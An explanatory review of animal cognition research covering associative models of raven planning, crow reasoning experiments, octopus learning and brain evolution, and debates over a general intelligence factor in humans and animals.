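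Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, showed that a fairly simple learning rule can produce most of this behaviour. His simulated animal has two kinds of memory. One, written $v_{S \to B}$, is the estimated value of performing behaviour $B$ in response to stimulus $S$. The other, $w_S$, is the value of the stimulus itself. Whenever the animal meets $S$, does $B$ and then meets a new stimulus $S'$, both memories change:

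$$\Delta v_{S \to B} = \alpha_v \,(u_{S'} + w_{S'} - v_{S \to B})$$

$$\Delta w_S = \alpha_w \,(u_{S'} + w_{S'} - w_S)$$

Here $u$ is a stimulus's inborn value, which is high for food and zero for a bottle cap. The learning rates $\alpha_v$ and $\alpha_w$ determine how far each memory moves towards the value of what came next. The animal usually chooses the behaviour with the highest $v$, but sometimes tries others.

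Suppose a raven takes a token, meets the trading partner, hands the token over and gets food. Lind set the value of this food at 6 and both learning rates at 0.2. If the token and the partner start with no value, and we leave out the small penalty he gave each action, the partner is worth a fifth of 6, or 1.2, after the first trade. The token is still worth nothing, because the partner had no value when the raven picked the token up. On the second trade, the token leads to a partner worth 1.2, so the token's value rises to a fifth of that, or 0.24. Value keeps passing back in this way with each trade. After 35 completed trades, the number in the ravens' training, the token is worth almost 6, whereas the small reward is worth only 2.

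Psychologists call this process conditioned reinforcement. It also explains why a rabbit that has often heard a clicker before getting food will work just to hear the click. A simulated raven picks the token on its first test because the token has already become valuable. An overnight delay makes little difference because the raven does not forget these values. As long as the token is worth more than the small reward, the raven turns the reward down without needing a separate capacity for self-control.

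The rule can even account for the effect of the delay. In the first three experiments, the ravens chose the object at one time and got food for using it at another, so only every second choice of the object led directly to food. In experiment 4, every choice led directly to food, and the ravens did this experiment last, after many more rewarded trials.

This result depends on conditioned reinforcement. When Lind removed the second equation, the simulated ravens could not learn to choose the stone or token and increasingly took the small reward instead. Many researchers on animal cognition are therefore right to assume that the simplest kind of associative learning fails, but a slightly richer kind succeeds.

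Lind's model does not match the ravens' behaviour perfectly. It underestimates how well they did with the stone, and it predicts that they would almost never choose the small reward over the token, though they did so on 27% of trials. The model also does not apply to experiments on food storing. Lind claims only that associative learning could explain the ravens' behaviour, and his simulations support that claim without showing that ravens cannot plan.

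Lind ran the same model on an earlier study of orangutans and bonobos that saved tools for later use, and it reproduced most of those results too. The model scored higher when simulating ravens than when simulating apes, because the ravens had received more training and had learned beforehand that the other objects were useless. Ravens and apes may therefore have similar scores because both learn by association, and the ravens' advantage may be due to their training.

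A better test would use two tools of equal value that open different boxes. The experimenter would show the raven which box was coming the next day, remove the box, and then offer both tools. Under Lind's model, the raven would have no preference between the tools, but a raven that planned for the next day would take the one that opens the coming box.

### Relations, brackets and shapes

Relational reasoning means comparing relations rather than objects, as in seeing that A is to B as C is to D. In 2015 Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported that two hooded crows could match relations. The birds had already learned to match identical pictures. When a sample card showed two identical items, they had to choose another card with two identical items, none of which appeared on the sample. When the sample's items differed, they had to choose a card whose items also differed. The crows did this without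 any training on relations, which is more than pigeons did in the matching experiments that Colombo and Scarf reviewed. But a crow might succeed by matching how uniform the cards look, which is simpler than completing an analogy between unfamiliar relations.

Some theorists think recursion, the embedding of a structure inside another of the same kind, sets human thought apart. *Recursive sequence generation in crows* (Liao, Brecht and colleagues, 2022) tested two carrion crows with brackets on a touchscreen. The birds first learned to peck the brackets in the orders { ( ) } and { [ ] }. The experimenters then showed them the two inner pairs together for the first time and rewarded any order. The crows produced a nested sequence such as ( [ ] ) on 80 of 212 trials, or 38%, and a crossed one such as ( [ ) ] on 38 trials. Only two of the 24 possible orders are nested, so chance is about 8%.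 Three- and four-year-old children do about as well as the crows, while monkeys needed extra training to reach this level.

*Sequences and animal intelligence* sets out an associative explanation proposed by Arnaud Rey and Joël Fagot. The closing brackets had a border around them and always came last during training, so a crow could learn to leave bordered symbols until the end. Suppose it pecks ( and then [. It pecks ] next, because ] always came straight after [ in training. Only ) is left, because the crow has learned not to peck a symbol twice. It has produced ( [ ] ) without using a rule about nesting. Baboons trained on pairs of shapes also spontaneously put them in nested order, as Rey, Perruchet and Fagot reported in *Centre-embedded structures are a by-product of associative learning and working memory constraints*.

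Liao and colleagues had foreseen part of this objection and also tested the crows with three pairs. The most informative trials combined pairs that had held the same position in different training sequences, so the order of the pairs was ambiguous. The crows nested the brackets correctly on 266 of 863 such trials, or 31%. Liao and colleagues compare this with a chance level of less than 1%, but that is too low if the birds had learned to leave the bordered brackets until last. A crow that pecked the three opening brackets and then the three closing ones at random would produce a nested sequence one time in six, or about 17%. The crows still did better than that, but training had also taught them which brackets tend to close early or late, which could account for some of the difference.

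A clearer test would be to train crows on two pairs and see whether they could nest three. Liao and colleagues chose not to do this, partly because even children struggle to extend nesting to a new depth. That is a fair reason not to expect crows to succeed, but without the test we don't know whether they learned a general rule.

The geometry experiment has fewer problems of this kind. In *Crows recognize geometric regularity*, Schmidbauer, Hahn and Nieder (2025) trained two carrion crows to find the odd one out among six shapes, such as a crescent among stars. They then showed the birds six four-sided figures, one with a displaced corner. The figures varied in size and orientation, and the crows had never had to tell four-sided figures apart in this task. Over the first 60 trials, one crow was right 48% of the time and the other 57%, compared with 17% for guessing. Like people, both crows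 did better with regular figures such as squares than with irregular ones, and they did so from the early trials.

Baboons had not shown this effect in an earlier experiment, so some researchers suggested that only humans have it. But the comparison doesn't show that crows are better than baboons at geometry, because the experiments differed. In the crows' version, the corner had moved by 75% of the average distance between corners, compared with 33% for the baboons. The crows had also met a stricter standard in training. They did poorly with the rhombus although it is fairly regular, and Schmidbauer and colleagues suspect that its altered versions looked less different from the original. The crows' success may therefore depend on how different the odd shape looks as well as on how regular the original is.

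Each of these three studies tested only two birds, which is enough to show that some crows can do a task but gives little idea of what most crows can do.

### A failure with causes and a broad test battery

In 2014 Alex Taylor and colleagues described an artificial problem that two-year-old children solved but New Caledonian crows did not. Solving it required seeing that one event caused another, then finding a new way to cause the first event on purpose. People can often do this. Someone who notices that a branch drops fruit when the wind shakes it, for example, may decide to shake the branch.

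The crows' skill with tools evidently did not give them this ability, or at least did not let them use it here. Other corvid researchers disputed the result the following year, so it is too early to conclude that no crow can do this. The experiment is still important because it requires an action that has never been rewarded before. A rule like Lind's can spread value to the steps that lead to food, but only after the animal has performed them.

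Single experiments like these cannot show how broad a bird's abilities are. In 2020 Simone Pika and colleagues gave eight hand-raised ravens a battery of tests designed for primates and adapted for birds. The tests covered quantities, causes, space, social learning, communication and the understanding of others. The team tested the birds repeatedly between the ages of four and 16 months. The ravens' scores were similar to those of chimpanzees and orangutans on most of the tests, but not on the spatial ones. The ravens did about as well at four months as they did later.

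This is better evidence of breadth than any number of separate successes by different birds. But apes had also done about as well as small children on the physical tasks in the original battery, though only children go on to learn algebra. So the battery can show that ravens and apes share many basic skills, but not that they have similar capacities to learn.

### Bird and mammal circuits that arose separately

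The pallium is the part of the vertebrate forebrain that includes the mammalian cortex and the regions with comparable functions in birds. In both mammals and birds, information from the eyes and ears passes through a similar series of regions in the pallium. Biologists have long disagreed about whether birds and mammals inherited these circuits from their common ancestor or evolved them separately.

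Three papers published together in *Science* in 2025 addressed this question by comparing how the cells develop and which genes they use. In one, Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues followed the neurons of these circuits in embryos of chickens, geckos and mice. The neurons formed at different times and in different parts of the developing brain, and their gene activity diverged early on. Matching parts of a circuit inherited whole from a common ancestor should develop in much the same way, so the team concluded that birds and mammals had probably arrived at similar circuits by convergent evolution.

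The separate circuits of birds and mammals seem to have evolved partly from older types of cell. In another of the papers, Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues found that birds share most types of inhibitory neuron, which dampen the activity of other cells, with mammals and reptiles. Excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, are also similar in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. Elsewhere in the pallium they have diverged much more, although some types in birds still resemble types in the mammalian cortex.

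These results make it more plausible that different brain designs can support similar abilities, but they concern sensory circuits in chickens, not reasoning in crows. The behaviour of crows is still the main evidence that a brain without a layered neocortex can do what an ape's does, and that evidence is fairly good for the skills in Pika's battery. It doesn't show what the two kinds of brain have in common, though Cantlon and Piantadosi, in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, point to a similar density of neurons.

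### What crows are not known to do

Crows are not known to use anything like human language, in which speakers combine words to express new thoughts. No one has clearly shown that they have cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and techniques that improve over generations beyond what one individual could invent. New Caledonian crows' tool designs differ by region. Some researchers think young crows learn the local designs from their elders, but others explain the differences without culture. Biologists have watched these birds closely for only a few decades, which may be too short to see a design improve.

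Nobody has run the tests that would show whether a crow could nest brackets more deeply than in its training, or whether a raven would choose, from two equally valuable tools, the one it will need the next day. Researchers know even less about how learning in one domain affects learning in another. The two bracket-pecking crows took an average of eight days to learn each of their first sequences. A useful experiment would compare birds like these with untrained crows on an unrelated problem, such as a new kind of tool. If both groups did equally well, the trained crows would have learned a skill without becoming better at learning in general.

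## Octopuses: problem solving with a short life and little social learning

Crows and apes have very different brains, but both live for many years, look after their young and keep the same companions for a long time. Most shallow-water octopuses live for only a year or two, mostly alone. Yet they open jars, use tools and avoid places where they have recently hunted. They are therefore a good test of whether complex behaviour requires a long life and company.

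Octopuses are cephalopods, a group of molluscs that also includes squid, cuttlefish and nautiluses. Their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago, so any complex ability that octopuses share with crows probably evolved independently. According to *Giant genome of the vampire squid*, the octopus lineage had separated from that of squid and cuttlefish by about 260 to 235 million years ago, which makes octopuses almost as distant from cuttlefish as crows are from primates. Some of the best-known results on cephalopod intelligence come from cuttlefish and may not hold for octopuses.

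### Eight arms and one brain

An octopus has about 500 million neurons, and *How octopuses use and recruit additional arms* puts roughly 330 million of them outside the central brain. Most of these are in the arms, which largely control their own movement. *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus* explains that the brain seems to send out a general programme, such as reaching, and the nerve cord in the arm works out the details. An arm disconnected from the brain can still reach, probe, grip with its suckers and pull back from something harmful, and its movements resemble those of an arm on an intact octopus.

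These findings only weakly support the popular claim that each arm thinks for itself, though they help explain why people make it. A vertebrate's spinal cord can also produce walking movements and reflexes with little or no input from the brain, and few people would say that a leg thinks. The claim would be more interesting if an arm could learn by itself, or if the brain could not control where an arm goes.

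Octopuses can learn to use what they see to guide a single arm. *Octopus vulgaris uses visual information to determine the location of its arm*, by Gutnick, Byrne and colleagues, describes a 2011 experiment in which octopuses had to put one arm into a maze with three choices and reach a compartment with a visual mark on it. They learned to guide the arm to the mark. Earlier evidence had suggested that they couldn't, because octopuses had consistently failed tasks in which they had to combine what they saw with knowledge of where their arms were. The zoologist Martin Wells doubted that any soft-bodied animal had a system for doing this, and electrical recordings had found no clear map of the body in the octopus's higher motor centres.

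Gutnick, Zullo and colleagues (2020), in *Use of Peripheral Sensory Information for Central Nervous Control of Arm Movement*, used two-choice mazes to test whether the brain also uses what a single arm feels. The octopus had to use its sense of the arm's position in one type of maze and touch in the other. Ellenby (2020), in *Video showing octopuses navigating the maze*, describes how the octopuses tended to push the arm straight to the left or right in the position maze and to search more slowly in the touch maze.

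Most importantly, once the octopuses had learned either type of maze, they could solve it with arms they had not used before. If each arm had learned separately, a new arm would have had to start from the beginning. *Do octopuses' arms have a mind of their own?*, an account by the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), reports the researchers' conclusion that the learning happens in the brain, which then makes it available to every arm.

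The switch between arms doesn't quite prove this, because the nerves outside the brain can coordinate some activity between arms, and one arm might pass information directly to another. But the brain is a much more likely place for the learning. *Grow Smart and Die Young* (Amodio, Boeckle and colleagues, 2019) notes that the brain's vertical lobe is central to learning and memory in octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. An octopus therefore seems to learn as one animal, even though its arms work out many of their own movements. A preprint of the 2020 study *Octopus Vulgaris Uses Proprioceptive and Tactile Information to Direct The Movement* similarly concludes that the arms can do a lot independently, but that the brain has considerable control over them.

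### Jars, coconut shells and reversals

Depending on a clam's size and species, wild octopuses may pull the shell open or drill a hole in it and inject a toxin. In captivity, they take the lids off jars to reach prey. They can also pull an L-shaped food container out of a crevice whichever way it is turned, even when they cannot see it. Amodio and colleagues argue that trial and error alone cannot explain these results. They also warn that simple mechanisms can produce flexible behaviour, and that researchers have rarely tested which mechanisms produce it in cephalopods. Octopuses find much of their food by feeling around in crevices, so evolution may have prepared them for the container problem.

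The best-known case of octopus tool use is the veined octopus carrying coconut shells, which Julian Finn and colleagues described in 2009. The octopus fits two halves together as a shelter, which is useful where there are few rocks to hide under. Carrying the shells makes it easier for predators to spot, so it seems to accept more danger now for protection later. This may be planning, but Amodio and colleagues point out that the octopus might carry shells because they once helped it to escape, much as the token gained its value in Lind's model of ravens. Observations in the wild cannot easily separate the two explanations, and nobody has yet done the controlled experiments that could.

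Octopuses look less exceptional in reversal learning. In these tests, an animal learns which of two options brings a reward, and the experimenter swaps the options each time the animal has adjusted. An animal that needs fewer attempts with each new swap has learned something about this type of problem as well as the current answer. *Reversal of a Spatial Discrimination Task in the Common Octopus (Octopus vulgaris)* reports that octopuses managed up to 13 reversals. Some improved until they made 20 to 30 errors per reversal, and the best single result was seven. Cuttlefish in another study got down to one or two errors, and American cockroaches learned to reverse a choice between smells in a single trial.

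The tests were too different to show that cockroaches are more intelligent than octopuses. The cuttlefish, for example, were trying to escape from an unpleasant chamber. Bublitz, Weinhold and colleagues (2017), in *Reconsideration of Serial Visual Reversal Learning in Octopus (Octopus vulgaris)*, also point out problems with earlier octopus experiments, in which some experimenters gave the animals practice with the new correct option after each swap, used strong punishment, or may have given unintended clues.

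*Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* attributes the octopus's behaviour to domain-general cognition, meaning abilities that work in many kinds of situation. Such abilities would be close to general intelligence, but the evidence comes mostly from separate experiments, often on different species, rather than from a broad battery of tests like the one Pika gave to ravens.

### Evidence for learning by observation and self-control

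In 1992 Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto reported that octopuses can learn by watching each other, which is surprising in such a solitary animal. They trained some octopuses to attack one of two balls of different colours while others watched. The observers then tended to attack the same ball without being trained to. Other researchers soon questioned the experiment, and there have been few independent replications. Fiorito also co-wrote Amodio's review, which leaves the result out of its survey of the most striking cephalopod behaviour.

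Even if the result is right, it may not require much more than association. The demonstrator might have drawn the observers' attention to one ball. Octopuses already know how to attack things, so the observers only had to learn which ball to choose. *A Comparison of Individual Learning and Social Learning in Zebrafish* explains that copying an unfamiliar action would be a serious problem for standard theories of association.

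The best-known evidence of self-control in cephalopods comes from cuttlefish. In a delayed gratification test, an animal can take a less preferred reward immediately or wait for a better one. Alexandra Schnell and colleagues reported in 2021 that cuttlefish waited for better food, sometimes for about two minutes. This ability interests researchers partly because it seems to go with doing well on other tests. *Waiting for a better possibility* describes such a relationship in humans and chimpanzees. But cuttlefish often have to stay still to remain camouflaged, so their patience could be a specialised skill.

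Cuttlefish also provide evidence of memory for what, where and when. In *Episodic-like memory is preserved with age in cuttlefish*, the experimenters put two kinds of prey in different places, then replaced the less preferred prey after one hour and the preferred prey only after three. A cuttlefish therefore had to remember its last meal to know where to look. These experiments make it more plausible that octopuses have similar abilities, but researchers would have to test octopuses to find out.

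### Hunting with fish

The most detailed evidence of octopuses responding to other animals comes from mixed hunting groups on coral reefs. Sampaio, Sridhar and colleagues (2024), in *Multidimensional social influence drives leadership and composition-dependent success in octopus–fish hunting groups*, filmed 13 hunts in the Red Sea, each by a day octopus and several fish. They used two cameras to reconstruct the animals' movements in three dimensions. When one animal moved away from another and the second followed, they counted a pull. They counted an anchor if the second stayed put and the first came back.

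Goatfish, especially the blue form of one species, did most of the pulling. They explored and suggested where the group might go, while the octopus, which did most of the anchoring, largely determined whether and when it went. The octopuses also punched fish with one arm, mainly the blacktip grouper, which tends to wait for others to find food. Octopuses punched less when blue goatfish were present.

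Hunting with the right fish seems to help the octopus, which catches hidden prey by spreading the web of skin between its arms over a piece of coral or rock. Octopuses hunting alone did this about 7.6 times in 100 seconds, for an average of 4.6 seconds each time. With blue goatfish but no blacktips, they did it only 2.4 times, for an average of 13.8 seconds. Multiplying these averages gives totals of about 35 and 33 seconds, so octopuses with goatfish spent about the same time on far fewer places.

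Sampaio and colleagues could not see how much the octopuses caught, so they tested whether longer stops indicated food by putting out structures with and without it. The octopuses stayed longer on the structures with food. They were no more likely to choose those than the empty ones, but fish had already attacked about 95% of the structures they covered. This is good evidence that octopuses use fish to judge where food might be. It is weaker evidence that the fish improve the octopus's catch, because the researchers did not control which fish joined each hunt, and blue goatfish might prefer places with more prey.

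An octopus could learn to follow fish through association, since there is often food where a fish attacks a rock. Choosing when to follow, and which fish to punch, still takes considerable flexibility. But the octopus is using the fish to find food, which is different from learning a new technique from them.

### The puzzle of a short and solitary life

Researchers developed most theories about the evolution of intelligence to explain primates. According to the social intelligence hypothesis, intelligence evolved to help animals deal with companions and rivals. According to the ecological intelligence hypothesis, it evolved to help them get food that is hard to find or process. Researchers usually link both hypotheses to a long life, because a large brain takes time and energy to grow and an animal that lives longer has more time to benefit from it. Intelligence may also help an animal live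 longer.

Octopuses are a problem for this account. According to *Alternative Animal Models of Aging Research*, those in shallow water usually live for one or two years and those in cold or deep water for about seven to ten. Both breed once and die after the eggs hatch. Amodio and colleagues think the loss of the shell explains this. Early cephalopods had an external shell, as nautiluses still do. Around 275 million years ago, the shell became internal in the ancestors of squid and cuttlefish and disappeared in the ancestors of octopuses.

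Losing the shell opened up new habitats and food sources but left the animals with little protection. An animal likely to be eaten soon does better to breed early than to save its energy for later years, so predation favoured short lives. It also favoured animals that could choose the right defence. Young cuttlefish, for example, display false eyespots to predators that hunt by sight but flee at once from those that hunt by smell. A varied diet may have added to the pressure. Common octopuses in South Africa eat more than 35 species, many of which they must find and extract.

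Comparisons among molluscs support the lifespan part of this account. Nautiluses, which kept their shells, live for up to 20 years and breed several times. Deep-sea octopuses, which probably face few predators, can guard a single clutch of eggs for more than 50 months. However, several groups of sea slugs and their relatives also lost their shells and evolved short lives, but did not evolve large brains. Amodio and colleagues reply that cephalopods already had a more complex brain when they lost their shells. That is plausible, but it means that losing the shell was not enough by itself to produce a large brain.

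In *Can Intelligence Gradually Evolve in a Shell?*, Mollo, Amodeo and Ghiselin (2019) objected that intelligence must have evolved before cephalopods lost their shells, because soft animals with neither would have died out. Schnell, Ostojic and Fiorito reply in *Shell Loss in Cephalopods* that their own hypothesis doesn't need intelligence to appear suddenly, and that molluscs can lose their shells before they evolve another defence. The two sides may disagree less than it seems, since both allow for gradual evolution. If the shell shrank slowly, each reduction could have favoured slightly more flexible behaviour.

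Nautiluses could help settle this because they still have the shell. *The Current State of Cephalopod Science* recommends a broader survey of what they can learn. If they learned nearly as well as octopuses, the loss of the shell would probably explain less. The paper also lists other possible contributors to cephalopod cognition, including sophisticated vision, unusually large neurons and the editing of RNA, the molecule that carries instructions from genes.

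### Larger brains near the seafloor

*Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) compares 79 species of octopus, squid and cuttlefish. It begins with a mathematical model in which a larger brain uses more energy but stores more useful knowledge. For animals that learn mostly by trial and error, the model predicts larger brains where there are plenty of calories for an animal that knows how to get them. It also predicts that living in groups will make little difference to brain size, or may even go with smaller brains.

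The results mostly fit. After allowing for body size and ancestry, Basava and colleagues found that species living on or near the seafloor had larger brains than those in open water, by an estimated 0.58 standard deviations (95% interval 0.08 to 1.07). Species in shallower water also tended to have larger brains. The estimate for social species was −0.26, but its interval (−0.60 to 0.17) is also compatible with a small positive effect. The pattern was similar when they left out octopuses, none of which they classed as social.

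This is useful evidence against the idea that large brains always require a complex social life. It is weaker evidence about what made cephalopod brains large. Basava and colleagues did not measure calories directly, and they note that larger brains might have allowed some species to move to more demanding habitats. Their data on predators were too patchy to test the role of predators in Amodio's account. They studied brain size because there was too little information on learning and problem solving to draw conclusions about those abilities.

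Still, their finding about depth does not fit well with the usual link between large brains and long lives. Deep-sea octopuses seem to live longer than shallow-water ones, yet deep-sea cephalopods tend to have smaller brains. Amodio's account would explain this by the lack of predators, and Basava's model by the lack of food. Both are scarce in the deep sea, so comparing species by depth alone cannot show which matters more. It would be better to compare shallow-water species that have similar food but different numbers of predators.

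### Octopuses and humans compared

Octopuses and humans differ in many ways that might affect how much they learn. Researchers have measured some of these differences fairly directly and only inferred others.

| | Octopus | Human | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily control | The arms work out many of their own movements | The brain has direct connections to some of the neurons that drive muscles | Measured, but any effect on general intelligence is inferred |
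| Lifespan | Usually one or two years in shallow water | Several decades | Measured |
| Teaching | None known | Common | Inferred for octopuses from a lack of observations and little contact between generations |
| Accumulation of knowledge | None known | Techniques improve over many generations | Inferred for octopuses on the same grounds |

The difference in bodily control is the most obvious but may be the least important for learning, since an octopus can use what it learned with one arm to guide another. Lifespan probably matters more. An octopus has very little time to learn, and a mother dies after her eggs hatch, so she cannot teach her young skills such as opening clams.

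Researchers could test part of this by removing an organ called the optic gland. Octopuses without it live longer and stop caring for their eggs. If they kept learning to solve new kinds of problems in their extra time, a short life probably limits what ordinary octopuses can do. If they stopped improving, the limit more likely lies in how they learn, although the operation might also affect learning directly.

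A longer life would probably not be enough for octopuses to build up knowledge over generations as humans do. They would also have to tolerate each other, and in many species a young octopus that approached an older one to learn from it might well be eaten. Basava and colleagues found records of cannibalism in 21 of the 79 cephalopod species they studied, and hardly any information either way about the rest. Some octopuses do tolerate each other to a degree. Mated pairs of larger Pacific striped octopuses have shared dens and food, so the species is a good one to study for social learning.

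## Whether one general ability runs through people and animals

Dogs do well on tasks that involve people but poorly on tasks that involve pulling strings. Such uneven results could mean that animals have many separate abilities and no general one, or that each animal has some general ability with specialities on top of it. Nobody has given octopuses a broad enough set of tests to show how their abilities are related. Psychologists have argued about a similar question in humans for more than a century, and much of the research on animals uses their methods.

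### What a factor is

The g factor goes back to 1904, when the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who scored well on one mental test tended to score well on quite different ones. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations the positive manifold. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise together perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means knowing one score does not help predict the other.

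Spearman explained the pattern with a factor, a hypothetical quantity that would account for the correlations. Suppose everyone has some level of g, and each test score depends partly on g and partly on things that matter only for that test. A test's loading, written $\lambda$, is its correlation with g. If nothing but g links two tests, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings:

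$$r_{ij} = \lambda_i \lambda_j$$

Tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should therefore correlate at 0.56. Factor analysis starts with the correlations and finds the loadings that fit them best.

In humans, g typically accounts for about 40% of the variation in test scores, as Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) report in *The evolution of general intelligence*. It also predicts school results, job performance and even health, usually better than narrower abilities. So g is a useful predictor, but it is not yet a mechanism that explains the scores. People who run fast also tend to jump far and lift heavy weights, so a statistician could extract a fitness factor from their results. That factor might reflect a strong heart or the habit of training many muscles at once, and the calculation would be the same either way. The same problem arises with common factors in AI benchmark scores.

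### Three ways to get g without a general ability

Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that Spearman's correlations did not require a general ability. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 small processes, all independent and equally important, and people differ in which of them are strong. One test draws on 400 of the processes at random and another on 500. About half of the first test's 400 will also be among the second test's 500, so the tests share about 200. People who happen to be strong in those 200 will tend to do well on both tests. The expected correlation is the number of shared processes divided by the geometric mean of the numbers each test uses:

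$$r = \frac{200}{\sqrt{400 \times 500}} \approx 0.45$$

In general, if the tests use proportions $p$ and $q$ of the processes, the correlation is $\sqrt{pq}$, which here is $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.5}$.

This equals $\sqrt{p} \times \sqrt{q}$, which has the same form as Spearman's product of loadings. A factor analysis of many such tests would find a single factor, with loadings of about 0.63 for the first test and 0.71 for the second. The factor would correspond to a person's average strength across all 1,000 processes, but no part of the mind would function as a general ability. Correlations alone therefore cannot show whether Spearman or Thomson was right.

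Real tests do not draw on processes at random. Two vocabulary tests probably share more processes than a vocabulary test and a jigsaw puzzle do, which would explain why real scores also form clusters. Thomson's account can allow for this, but predicting which tests will overlap then requires another theory.

In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation, called mutualism, in which abilities start out independent but help each other to grow. A child with a large vocabulary finds reading easier, for example, and reading then adds to the child's vocabulary. If two abilities have natural limits that vary equally but are unrelated, and each ability ends up at its own limit plus a fifth of the other's final level, the two will correlate at about 0.38. Burkart and colleagues add that larger brains take longer to mature, which gives abilities more time to help each other.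 Mutualism might therefore explain some differences between species as well as between people.

In 2016 Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory, in which the overlap is not random. Most tests require a few shared control processes, such as holding information in mind and ignoring distractions, along with processes specific to the test's subject. Someone with weak control processes will struggle with most tests, and strong spatial skills, for example, cannot fully make up for this. In this theory, the g factor results from the overlap and does not cause anyone's score. Working memory, the ability to briefly hold and use information, does correlate with g at about 0.72 on average. But Burkart and colleagues note that control processes alone do not supply the reasoning and learning that people usually mean by intelligence.

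These accounts differ in what they predict if a single process improves.

| Account | Why scores correlate | Likely effect of improving one process |
|---|---|---|
| One general ability | Every test depends on it | Improving the general ability raises all scores |
| Thomson's sampling | Tests share many small processes | A slight gain on the tests that use the process |
| Mutualism | Abilities help each other to grow | Gains spread gradually to other abilities |
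| Process overlap | Most tests need the same control processes | A broad gain from better control, a narrow gain from anything else |

Experiments on mice partly test process overlap. Extensive training of working memory improved the mice's g, mostly by improving their selective attention, and the benefit was smaller when the training demanded less attention. Process overlap predicts roughly this result, but a defender of one general ability could reply that attention is a large part of that ability. In humans, such training has had mixed results, and some of the gains may come from learning better strategies for the tests.

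### Common factors in mice, apes and dogs

The most thorough animal research uses mice. In a standard set of tests, they learn to fear a signal, avoid something unpleasant, tell smells apart and find their way through a maze and a pool of water. Mice that learn one of these tasks quickly tend to learn the others quickly, and g usually accounts for 30% to 40% of the variation. In a sample of 43 mice, g was unrelated to general activity, the senses, movement or direct measures of fear. In another experiment, mice with higher g were better at working out the meaning of a new item by elimination, much as the border collie Rico seemed to do with new names.

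The evidence from apes is less consistent. Esther Herrmann and colleagues analysed the results of 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children on 15 tasks and did not find a general factor (g) in either group. William Hopkins and colleagues later found one in 99 chimpanzees on a similar set of tasks, and again when they retested 86 of them two years later. The result can depend heavily on whether researchers "rotate" their factors, which means dividing up the shared variation so that clusters of tests stand out more clearly. Rotation can hide a general factor, and in Hopkins's data g appeared only without it. Herrmann's failure to find g even in children suggests that something about the tasks or the analysis was unsuitable, though mutualism would also predict weaker correlations at that age.

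Burkart and colleagues conclude that the evidence from primates and mice fits general abilities better than separate specialised abilities alone. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, object that g is "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait" and so cannot show how a mind works or evolved. Arden and Zietsch (2017) make much the same objection in the title of their reply, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. Arden had co-written a paper reporting a g factor in dogs the year before, so a researcher can accept the factor without accepting Burkart's interpretation.

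*General cognitive performance declines with female age* describes another problem, specific to animal tests. If every task in a set depends on associative learning, or learning what leads to what, animals that are good at it will do well on all of them. The resulting factor may be real but not very general. This is a serious concern for the mouse tests, most of which involve this kind of learning.

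*How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues, 2020) combined 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive measures in animals. The average correlation was 0.185 (95% interval 0.087 to 0.287), so two typical measures share about 3% of their variation. Poirier and colleagues consider this relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals.

The low average may seem to contradict the mouse results, but the two are compatible. Most animal studies extract g with principal component analysis. If $k$ tests all correlate with each other at $r$, the first component accounts for this share of the total variation:

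$$\frac{1 + (k-1)r}{k}$$

With five tests and a correlation of 0.185, a g factor explains about 35% of the variation, which is in the usual range for mice. Five unrelated tests would still give 20%. Quite weak correlations can therefore produce a percentage this high, and such percentages are hard to compare between studies that use different numbers of tests.

However, unreliable tests make correlations look weaker than they are. If half the variation in each score is noise, a true correlation of 0.37 will appear as 0.185. Animals get distracted, guess and lose interest, so Poirier's average is probably weak partly because of the tests. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* suggests a similar explanation for why song sparrows' results, unlike those of other birds, produced two factors instead of one.

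The dog studies illustrate both problems. In *A general intelligence factor in dogs*, Arden and Adams (2016) tested 68 border collies on getting round a barrier, following a pointing finger and choosing the larger quantity. The best-fitting model had a general factor above three narrower ones, and the general factor accounted for 17% of the variation. In *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*, Bognár, Turcsán and colleagues (2024) criticise this study for using a single breed and only three kinds of task, one of them unreliable.

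Bognár and colleagues tested 129 dogs of many breeds on seven tasks. They dropped the pointing task because the dogs' scores were not consistent between sessions, so the study cannot show whether dogs that follow a point well are also good at other things. The remaining results formed two groups, one covering persistence, problem solving and memory, and the other covering two tasks in which dogs learned what earned them a reward. Scores for the two groups correlated at 0.47, and a model with a general factor above them fitted best. Dogs with a higher general score also needed fewer attempts to learn a separate task and then its reversal.

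With only two groups of tasks, though, a general factor above them adds little beyond the fact that the two groups correlate. The general score was also higher in dogs that were more active and more interested in new objects, so it might partly reflect eagerness to take part. Drugs that reduced anxiety made mice explore more but did not improve their learning, which is some evidence against this explanation, at least in mice.

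### Ranking primate species

Researchers can also ask whether some species do better than others across many tasks. Burkart and colleagues call a factor found in such comparisons G, to distinguish it from g, which summarises differences between individuals. In 2006 Robert Deaner and colleagues combined results from nine kinds of laboratory test on 24 groups of primates. A single score for each group correctly predicted 85% of the rankings, and great apes did better than all the others. Deaner and colleagues reported in 2007 that the score correlated with brain size.

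Simon Reader and colleagues (2011) instead counted published reports of new behaviours, tool use, learning from others, extracting hidden food and deceiving companions in 62 primate species. One factor accounted for 65% of the variation between species. Such counts depend partly on how closely people have watched each species, but Reader's ranking also correlated with Deaner's. Field reports and laboratory tests would probably not agree if each mostly measured quirks of its method.

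Studies that combine individuals from several species have been less successful at finding a general factor. Federica Amici and colleagues found none in 99 primates from seven species that had taken some of 17 tasks. Burkart and colleagues suggest that individual scores are noisier than species averages, and that species with similar general ability may differ mainly in their specialities. Both explanations are reasonable, but they were proposed after the result was known.

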